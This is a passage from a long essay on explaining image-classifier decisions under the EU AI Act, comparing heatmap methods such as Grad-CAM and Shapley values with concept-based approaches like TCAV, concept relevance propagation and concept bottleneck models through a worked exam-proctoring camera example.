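| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The feature maps [[0, 2], [0, 4]] and [[4, 0], [0, 2]] produce the heatmap [[0, 1], [0, 1.5]]. Its strongest colour is at the bottom right, where the candidate's hand is.

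The addition removes the information about which feature fired. If the camera instead used a single feature for hand signals, with the map [[0, 2], [0, 3]] and a weight of 0.5, the heatmap would be the same. Nobody could tell from the colours whether the model had responded to a phone or a gesture, even though the computer had separate numbers for each feature one step earlier.

Setting negative values to zero also hides evidence that the candidate might want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because negative areas probably belong to other categories, such as the cat in a picture when one is asking about the dog. An exam camera with a single score for misconduct has no other categories, so its negative areas are those that counted in the candidate's favour. In the example, the pen at the top left lowered the score, but the heatmap leaves it blank. Selvaraju and colleagues also suggest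 reversing the sign of the gradients to map the areas that count against a label, and a university could ask its provider for both maps.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks in the original paper produced 14-by-14 grids, which software stretched over the picture. On a frame 1,000 pixels wide, each cell would be about 71 pixels wide, so the meter and the fingers around it might share one or two cells.

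### Shapley values over regions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For images, the players are regions of the picture, and the payoff *v(S)* is the model's score when only the regions in the set *S* remain visible. With *n* regions in total, the value of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

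where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't include *i*. This is the average change in the score when region *i* appears, taken over all the orders in which the regions could appear.

With just two regions, the meter and the hand, suppose the camera's score is 0.10 when neither is visible, 0.50 for the meter alone, 0.20 for the hand alone and 0.91 for both. If the meter appears first, it adds 0.40 and the hand then adds 0.41. If the hand appears first, it adds 0.10 and the meter then adds 0.71. The averages are 0.555 for the meter and 0.255 for the hand, which add up to 0.81, the difference between the score with both and the score with neither. The hand gets substantial credit because the model responds much more strongly to an object that someone is holding.

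Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a general framework called SHAP on this idea. They proved that, within a broad class of methods that add up contributions, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. This gives SHAP a stronger theoretical basis than most of its rivals.

Exact calculation is rarely possible, however, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional region. In one experiment, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses a picture divided into 247 regions, which have 2²⁴⁷ combinations. Researchers therefore sample combinations or group the regions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) describes a three-level hierarchy that reduces the evaluations needed for 50 features from 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, to 4,096. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds its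 hierarchy from areas of similar colour and coherent shape instead of rectangular blocks, so the regions are more likely to follow an object's outline.

Someone must also decide what a "missing" region looks like. The 247-region experiment filled missing regions with the average of 50 random pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such composites can distort the attributions because they may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also cites work by Kumar and others on the limits of Shapley values when features depend on one another, as a hand and the object it holds do.

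| Method | Meaning of one number | What the numbers add up to | Choice that can change the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score per small change in a pixel | Nothing in particular | Whether to multiply by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | A pixel's share of the change from baseline to picture | Score minus baseline score | The baseline |
| LRP | A pixel's share of the score, passed back through the layers | The score, at least approximately | The rule for each layer |
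| Grad-CAM | Combined weighted response of all features at a place | Nothing in particular after ReLU | The layer |
| Shapley values | A region's average effect on the score | Score minus the score with every region missing | The regions and what replaces them |

Even mathematically well-founded methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, since only that input limits the result. Shapley values give each input half, since neither could raise the result alone. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". An affected person who receives one heatmap would not know that another well-founded method might have coloured the image differently.

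### What a trained reader can do with a map

The first argument for heatmaps is that organisations can train the people who read them, since Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern deployers and the staff who oversee a system. An invigilator who has learned that colour means only "this area raised the score" can use the map to decide where to look. In the exam hall, he would look at the candidate's hand, see a glucose meter and dismiss the flag. The map wouldn't show what the model had detected, but he could see what was there. He couldn't do this if he reviewed the flag the next day and the footage was blurred.

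Heatmaps are also useful for finding shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training pictures but have nothing to do with the task. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a popular search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82 per cent accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. Although the maps didn't identify gender as the problem, they gave the researchers enough information to find it in the training pictures, where 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, the retrained network reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

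The same could happen with the X-ray classifier. If one hospital treats most of the collapsed lungs and stamps its films with a marker in the corner, a model can learn to recognise the marker. A developer who saw a bright corner on the heatmap would suspect a problem immediately, because no lung is there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and ranks them by their attributions, which makes this kind of search more systematic. A corner that ranked near the top in film after film would be suspicious even if no single heatmap looked odd. A chest drain would be harder to identify as a shortcut because it lies over the lung, so a heatmap that highlights it could look sensible.

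*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) is the most developed philosophical defence of this view. It responds to critics such as Rudin, who argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the model. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Doctors often give reasons for a diagnosis that don't match how they reached it, and people still rely on those reasons. On this account, a heatmap is useful if it helps a doctor predict how the system will behave or gives her evidence for accepting or rejecting its output. They also cite an experiment in which heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy.

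Hatherley and colleagues' comparison with human experts is persuasive for doctors, who can check a map against their own reading of the X-ray, but less so for the exam candidate, who needs the real reason. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) objects that the map gives even a doctor at best a correlation and doesn't explain why a region supports the diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues themselves illustrate the difficulty with a manager who rejects a proposal and cites the budget, although he is worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but a colleague who finds the money will still be turned down.

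They don't claim that heatmaps suffice on their own. They call post-hoc explanations "not a 'silver bullet'", concede that such explanations can't reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious pattern, and recommend combining them with information about how the developers built and tested the system. The strongest case for heatmaps in the exam hall is similarly modest. The university would write a letter explaining the camera's role and the accusation, and attach the map as evidence of where the camera detected something. The defenders argue that the letter doesn't need to describe the model's features, since Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

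### Whether Article 86 covers influential features

Lawyers disagree about that last step, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry. Hacker, writing in 2024 about the Act's final text, does not think Article 86 covers "feature salience", meaning which input features most influenced the output, unless those features count as main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues reply that the weighting of influential features is one of the main elements, because it can reveal bias or discrimination in the specific case, and protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's aims.

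The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. The European Parliament's version of the article required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data". The final text replaced "parameters" with "elements" and dropped the input data. Hospes and colleagues see the new word as broader, since parameters are technical and elements need not be. They also don't conclude that deployers may now withhold the input data, because people can hardly exercise their rights without knowing which data the decision was based on. But the changes could equally mean that the negotiators deliberately removed the technical items. The purpose of the right is a better basis for argument than dictionary definitions.

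The doctor and nurse experiment supports the Austrian view. If a candidate's headscarf raised her score, she would need to know that to complain of discrimination, and a statement that the camera had flagged "prohibited behaviour" would hide it. Hacker's exception might lead to the same result, because it is hard to deny that a feature that tipped the score over the threshold was a main element of a decision based on that score. The two positions may therefore differ mostly when no single feature was decisive or when human reviewers had their own reasons.

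A heatmap is not a sufficient explanation under either position. If Hacker is right, the university may not have to tell the candidate which features were salient, so it could leave out the heatmap, but it would still have to explain the accusation. If Hospes and colleagues are right, it must tell her which factors influenced the decision, in an accessible and not too technical form. In the credit scoring they discuss, those factors have names, such as income, but a heatmap doesn't contain such names.

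Some commentators thought that a separate right to an explanation added little, because Articles 13 and 14 already require transparency and human oversight. Hospes and colleagues reply that neither article obliges the deployer to explain anything to the affected person, so even if a heatmap helps the invigilator, the university could still have to write to that person to explain the decision.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

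Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well explanation methods fit the law. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods cited by at least ten of the surveys. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and a legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires.

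They concluded that, under Article 86, an explanation must be faithful, robust and sparse. A faithful explanation includes all the features that influenced the output and no others. A robust explanation is similar for similar inputs (mandatory, with a weight of 1) and hard to manipulate (partly required, with a weight of 0.5). A sparse explanation contains few features. They divide each rating by 5, take a weighted average within each of these three groups and then average the groups.

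SHAP gets two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, two of 4 for robustness, and one of 3 for sparsity. These give scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. The table compares this with other methods. Sovrano and colleagues published the overall scores for the top three, and those in the last three rows are calculated from their ratings and formula.

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
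|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each feature | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules weighted with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Features whose presence or absence is decisive | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

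SHAP ranks first because its faithfulness rating is perfect and its robustness rating is high. But the perfect rating applies only to exact Shapley values, which normally have to be approximated for pictures, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations can be less faithful. The sparsity rating may also be too high here, because a SHAP map of the 247-region picture would consist of 247 numbers.

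The ratings are expert judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three researchers then changed every score. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this doesn't test the ratings. Sovrano also developed RuleSHAP, which is third in the published ranking, although CEM and DiCE tie with it under the same formula.

More importantly for heatmaps, the comparison includes only methods that work with any type of model, which excludes Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. Sovrano and colleagues also assessed what information a method extracts, not how it is presented, so they did not test how readers understand explanations, including image heatmaps. Their main proxy for clarity is sparsity, which depends on how many features an explanation contains, not on whether a person could name them. By this measure, one bright patch on a hand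 would score very well. They say that the scores do not prove compliance. Their results give some support for using SHAP as the technical basis of an explanation, which the deployer would then have to put into a form that people understand.

### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, accept that people misread these outputs and propose that the provider attach a card to each one, stating in plain language which conclusions the explanation supports and which it doesn't. The provider would have to run additional tests to write the card, but the reader would no longer need to be an expert on explanation methods.

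One of their examples is a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Her patient is 43, and the SHAP value for his age is −0.22. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while the value for a 53-year-old is around zero. The doctor may conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older. This can be wrong, because changing his age can also change the SHAP values of his other features. For instance, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as dangerous only at certain ages. In one case, the SHAP values for age rise as age increases, while the prediction for the patient falls.

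To write the card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the range of these changes as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor's conclusion is approximately right if the band is narrow, but she should not draw it if the band is wide. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative, in a precise mathematical sense, when the provider can guarantee that they vary little among similar cases, a guarantee that a single SHAP value does not provide.

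Günther and colleagues also wrote a card for a rejected loan applicant. In it, they advise her to increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old), which will work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. They also warn that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. This is much closer to what an affected person needs than a list of attributions. They suggest that providers could supply such cards under Article 13, and that deployers could use them to write the explanations they must give under Article 86.

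The cards are designed for tables of data such as age and income, and their inventors leave user studies to future work. The inventors mention an earlier proposal for image methods, saliency cards, but wrote their own for non-experts. Adapting the newer cards to images would take some thought, because it is unclear what change to a photograph would be comparable to making a patient ten years older. A provider could use neighbouring video frames as the similar cases, or add and remove objects in the image.

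A card for the candidate's heatmap might state that the coloured area raised her score, that the colour stayed on her hand in the neighbouring frames, and that editing out the object in her hand lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.62. It would also have to state that the map does not identify the object or show anything that lowered the score. An invigilator with this card would be less likely to treat the colour as proof of a phone.

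### The candidate's map

Of the four legal tests, the heatmap most easily meets the requirement that an explanation concern the specific decision. The provider computed the map from the candidate's own frame and score. However, the map concerns only the camera's output, and a person decided to annul her paper. The university could pass this test by adding a covering letter that explains the human part of the decision.

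The requirement that the recipient understand the explanation is harder to meet. With a card, the candidate would know what the colour means but not which accusation to answer. To tell her truthfully what the camera had detected, the provider would have to examine the model's features before Grad-CAM adds them together.

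## The case for explaining decisions in named concepts

Advocates of concept-based explanations say an explanation should state what the model detected as well as where, because people argue in named concepts. If an invigilator accuses a candidate of holding a phone or looking at a neighbour's desk, the candidate answers in the same terms.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe explanation in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as translating the pixel values and features a network computes with into the concepts people think in. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that heatmaps leave this translation to the reader.

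Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a heatmap what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, then removed the words to find out whether each network had used the picture or the word. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the word had been to the network. They correctly identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

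Some methods look for concepts in a trained model, while others build the concepts into the model so that it has to compute its score from them.

### Testing a finished model for a concept

Kim and colleagues' method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an equality body suspects that the exam camera gives higher scores to candidates who wear headscarves. The body collects pictures of people in headscarves and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the model and records the features in one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the headscarf pictures.

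The next step is to measure whether moving a picture's features in that direction would raise the score:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here *f(x)* is the list of feature values for picture *x*, *h* turns those values into the score before squeezing, and the concept vector *v* has length 1. With two features, if the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), S is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a small step towards "headscarf" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in a class for which S is positive. If S were positive for 180 of 200 frames labelled as cheating, the TCAV score would be 0.9.

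Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Tests on two widely used image classifiers showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. The equality body could look for discrimination in the same way, by testing a concept that the camera's provider would be unlikely to list. It would need access to the model, but sometimes only a few pictures, since thirty per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for the label "dumbbell".

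TCAV is less useful to the individual candidate because its score describes a whole class of pictures. S can be calculated for her frame alone, but *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that it then has the same weakness as a gradient. It measures how sensitive the model's score is to a concept, not how much the concept contributed to the decision. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of S, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one.

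Another limit of TCAV is that it can't reduce the weight a model gives to a concept. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease and found that, for mild cases, the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more advanced stage. This was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on these aneurysms.

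### One heatmap per feature

Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), explains single decisions. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by letting only chosen features pass relevance back to the pixels:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ

The symbols mean the same as in the LRP rule, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit *j*. The new term, δⱼ, is 1 for the features being examined and 0 for all others in that layer.

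Suppose the candidate's total of 2.31 reaches a layer where phone features receive 1.60, a hand-signal feature 0.40 and everything else 0.31. An ordinary heatmap merges these amounts. CRP can produce one map for the phone features, whose values sum to 1.60, and another for the hand signal, whose values sum to 0.40. Both may highlight her right hand, but she would now know that the phone features supplied 69 per cent of the total, which separates the two accusations that looked identical on the Grad-CAM map.

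A large share does not prove that the flag depended on those features. Achtibat and colleagues examined a watermarked picture of a safe and found that the model was using the watermark as evidence. When they switched off the 20 features most relevant to the watermarked region, one after another, the model still recognised the safe. The camera's provider could run the same test by switching off the phone features and checking whether the score fell below 0.80.

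CRP also did well in a user study with 25 people per explanation method. Participants judged from an explanation whether a black border had influenced a model's prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident. People who saw CRP rated their explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. The task was also easier than the candidate's, because participants knew which suspicious feature to look for.

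### How features get their names

A heatmap for "channel 274" means nothing until someone works out what that channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which a feature contributed most to a score, crop them to the relevant parts and look for what they have in common. They identified "red spot" and "black eyes" this way among the features behind a woodpecker's classification. They acknowledge that these names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples.

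Sometimes no single name fits a feature. One feature in the model with the watermark problem responded to thin white lettering, but for other labels it responded to a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, so "lettering" would be a fair name in some explanations but misleading in others.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a long list. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained several on the image-processing parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that accept both pictures and text. In simplified notation, the calculation is

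c = TopK(aW + b)

â = cW′ + b′

where *a* is the list of internal values at one position in the picture. The first line produces 8,192 new feature values, and TopK keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero. The second line tries to rebuild *a* from them. Since only a few features can be active at once, training favours features that each stand for something specific.

People can't name thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the pictures that activate a feature most and ask what the pictures have in common. The resulting description can include things that appear in the pictures but don't activate the feature. One feature responded to tangled branches, but its top pictures also contained birds, so the language model described it as a bird on a branch.

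Ferrando and colleagues' alternative starts with a blank white picture. They add the feature's direction to the model's internal values at every position, then ask the attached language model to describe the picture. Since the picture is empty, any content in the description should come from the added feature. They examined the 300 features for which this method most outperformed naming from top pictures on one measure. When the top pictures came with heatmaps, the conventional method labelled background features as animals in 125 of the 300 cases. The selection favoured the new method, so this is evidence that the error occurs, but it doesn't show how common the error is.

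They also checked the descriptions by having an image generator draw each one and measuring whether the feature responded more strongly to the drawings than to random pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the blank-picture method scored 0.68 for Gemma 3, top pictures with heatmaps 0.79, and a combination of the two 0.84. Even with the best available description for each feature, only about 5,000 of 7,690 working features passed the researchers' quality thresholds, so roughly a third had no reliable description.

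An exam camera could easily have the same problem with context. Photographs of phones in use nearly always include a hand, so a feature that responds to any small lit rectangle might get the name "hand holding a phone". The candidate would then face a more specific accusation than the model's calculation supports.

### Models that decide through concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a model to score a list of named concepts and then compute its decision from those scores alone, so there is no need to search for concepts afterwards. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and train it on pictures that people have labelled for each concept and for the final answer.

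Koh and colleagues built a bottleneck model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. When the researchers tried to recover the same concepts from a standard model with the kind of linear classifier TCAV uses, the error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model. A doctor who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can also change that concept's value, and the bottleneck model will recalculate the grade.

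An exam camera of this type might use three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. The final layer multiplies them by fixed weights and adds a constant:

| Concept | Score for the candidate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone in hand | 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.28 |
| Gaze away | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Second person | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Constant | | | −0.87 |
| Total | | | 2.31 |

The total of 2.31 gives the same score of 0.91 as before, but the candidate can now see why. The main accusation is that she was holding a phone. She shows the invigilator the glucose meter and her permit, and he changes "phone in hand" from 0.95 to 0. The total falls to 0.84 + 0.06 − 0.87 = 0.03, and the score falls to 0.51. This is below the threshold of 0.80, so the camera would not have flagged her.

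The correction challenges the decision by disputing one factual claim. The university can check that claim by looking at an object, and the camera's formula gives the result if she is right. She can also find out which arguments aren't worth making. If she proved only that she had been looking at her own paper, "gaze away" would fall to 0 but the score would still be 0.81. Named concepts make it easy to state counterfactuals like these, which are the kind the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

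The score of 0.51 doesn't prove that she was honest, and the university may have other evidence. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world. But the intervention does show how the model would have scored her without the phone, which is what she needs to know to contest the flag.

### When corrections work

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the model's concept values with those recorded by radiologists. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections worked best when the researchers trained the final part of the model on the true concept labels, although this version did slightly worse before any correction. When they gave too little weight to getting the concepts right during training, corrections made the results slightly worse.

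A provider that sells a camera with correctable concepts should therefore show that corrections reduce errors. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less when someone changes a concept, so deliberately wrong corrections are informative too. If reversing "phone in hand" barely changed the score in hundreds of test frames, the label would explain little about the decision.

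People also have to use the option to change the model's concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted pictures of sparrows into two species, with or without help from a concept bottleneck model that used six visible features, such as a striped chest. They were right 73 per cent of the time without help, 79 per cent with only the model's answer, 82 per cent when they also saw its concepts and 83 per cent when they could change those concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

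About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. The rest reached 86 per cent, significantly more than participants who saw only the answer, although the difference may be because they were more motivated. Overall, participants who could change concepts corrected 33 per cent of the wrongly detected ones and altered only 5 per cent of the correct ones.

In the other study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the concepts were vaguer, such as "time pressure". Being able to change the concepts made people no more accurate than seeing only the answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective and easy to identify as possible. "Phone in hand" meets this condition, because an invigilator can look at the phone. Judging whether a candidate's gaze was "away" would be much harder.

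### Concepts written by language models

Labelling concepts in thousands of pictures is expensive. Newer concept bottleneck models avoid this by using a language model to list the typical attributes of each class. A vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, then scores how well each picture matches each attribute. LaBo and Label-Free CBM are well-known examples.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious flaw in many of these designs. If the concept layer only multiplies the picture's features *a* by a table of weights *C*, and the final layer multiplies the result by another table *D*, the whole calculation is

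D(Ca) = (DC)a

The product DC is a table of weights, so the model can behave like an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law, and the model still recognised more than 85 per cent of pictures from 100 everyday categories. An explanation based on its top concepts could have given a Roman law term, such as "jurisprudentes", as the reason for classifying a picture as a dog.

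They fix this by inserting a step that sets negative values to zero, which keeps the two tables from merging. With this change, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. An assessment body could run the same check on an exam camera by retraining it with nonsense in place of "phone in hand" and "gaze away". If accuracy stayed the same, the names would not be constraining the calculation. The non-linear step doesn't rule out leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe.

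In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts first and name them at the end. They start with an opaque model that already does the task and the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they find the pictures on which their small concept model disagrees most with the opaque one, look for regions that only the opaque model uses, and add the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference. They then train the final model to work with any number of these concepts, taken in the order they were added, so it can use a few for easy pictures and more for hard ones.

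On six image and two text datasets, this approach came close to the opaque model's accuracy while using about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. A few dozen concepts are few enough to test automatically by editing pictures to see, for instance, whether a feature follows colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the results, because a correctly named concept can be a bad reason for a decision. "Desk reflection", for example, could accurately name something that should never count against a candidate.

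### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a decision by example, so they don't need named concepts. During training, the network selects parts of training pictures as typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get the score, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

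A prototype-based explanation would show the exam candidate a crop of her hand next to a training picture of a hand holding a phone, with a similarity score. She could reply that the object in her hand is not a phone. But she couldn't tell from the two pictures whether the similarity lay in the lit screen, the dark case or the position of her fingers, so she would still have to do some of the guessing that a heatmap requires. The prototypes may also show other people, whose privacy the university would have to protect.

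### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models from the start when decisions seriously affect people's lives. A separate explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones. She also shows that, for a picture of a husky, the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

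The point about agreement applies mainly to explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. TCAV and CRP are not imitations, because they calculate their results from the original network, though those results can be incomplete or badly named. Rudin also complained that European law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be faithful. The CJEU has since largely answered this question for the GDPR by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied".

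Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and calls the supposed trade-off a myth. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is interpretable. She presents this as a conjecture, and finding an interpretable model can be computationally hard.

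Her strongest evidence comes from tables of data, whose columns already have meanings. For images, she relies on prototype networks, which she helped develop and describes as approximately as accurate as the networks they came from. Results for concept bottlenecks vary:

| Task | Source | Opaque model | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading arthritis (error, lower is better) | Koh and colleagues | 0.441 | 0.418 |
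| Identifying 200 bird species | Koh and colleagues | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| 100 everyday categories, older image encoder | Tapli and colleagues | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| 100 everyday categories, newer image encoder | Tapli and colleagues | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 365 types of place | Tapli and colleagues | 47.3% | 35.4% |

The bottleneck did slightly better where medicine already had a suitable set of concepts. It did much worse at recognising places, which may be harder to describe with a list of attributes. With the newer encoder (the network that turns pictures into features), the gap in everyday categories nearly disappeared. Rudin is therefore right that a large loss isn't inevitable, but a provider can't assume there will be none.

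Koh and colleagues also found a case in which concepts made a model more robust. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, then shuffled the pairings of species and place for the test. The standard model was wrong 63 per cent of the time and the best bottleneck models 48 per cent. Several species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to confuse it with any of them.

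For an exam camera, lower accuracy could mean more false accusations. If a bottleneck raised the false alarm rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the system would flag about 30 of 990 honest candidates instead of 20. All 30 would have a specific claim to rebut, while the 20 might have only a heatmap. Which group is better off depends on how many of them clear their names, and the models' accuracy doesn't measure that.

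Rudin proposed a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule. Rudin expects resistance from companies whose profits depend on secret models, and concedes that applying the stricter rule too broadly could discourage industry from useful work.

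### Who chooses the words

With TCAV, anyone who has access to the model and suitable pictures can choose a concept. In a bottleneck, the provider chooses the concepts before the system goes on sale, perhaps with the help of a language model, and the affected person has no say. The exam camera's list contains only concepts that count against candidates. A fourth concept, "permitted medical device", with a weight of −2.0 and a score of 0.90, would have lowered the candidate's total from 2.31 to 0.51 and her score to 0.62. To include it, the provider would have had to think of diabetic candidates and collect pictures of their devices.

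Existing rules are a good source for the list of concepts. Exam regulations usually prohibit unauthorised devices and help from other people, but not looking away. If "gaze away" adds 0.84 to a total, the university has to justify penalising something that its own rules may allow and that some candidates do because of an eye condition. The bottleneck makes this penalty and its weight visible. For the X-ray classifier, the list should include "chest drain" as well as "visible lung edge", so that the doctor can set "chest drain" to zero and see whether the score stays high.

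In a strict bottleneck, an unnamed feature can affect the decision only by changing the score of a listed concept. If the system had learned to associate reflections on desks with phones, it could report "phone in hand" for a candidate with empty hands. That error is easy to refute. An error would be harder to notice if headscarves raised the "gaze away" score from 0.40 to 0.70. This would add 0.36 to the total, and the explanation would present possible discrimination as an ordinary observation about behaviour.

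*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models on an artificial task with pictures of robots, using a concept list known to lack the shape of the feet. Several of the models can pass information from the image to the decision without using the listed concepts, so in principle they could compensate for the missing one. None of them outperformed an ordinary network, even after the listed concepts were perfectly corrected. One model had encoded the foot shape but made little use of it. With automatically generated concept sets, corrections could lower accuracy.

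Koh and colleagues consider a similar side channel, a direct route from the image to the decision for whatever the concepts leave out. They warn that it prevents clean corrections, because it may also contain information about the concept being corrected. Suppose the exam camera had a side channel that added 1.50 to the candidate's total. Changing "phone in hand" to 0 would then leave 1.53 and a score of 0.82, so the camera would still flag her after she had disproved the main accusation. The university could prevent this by acting on a flag only if the named concepts reach the threshold by themselves.

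## The case for explanations written in ordinary language

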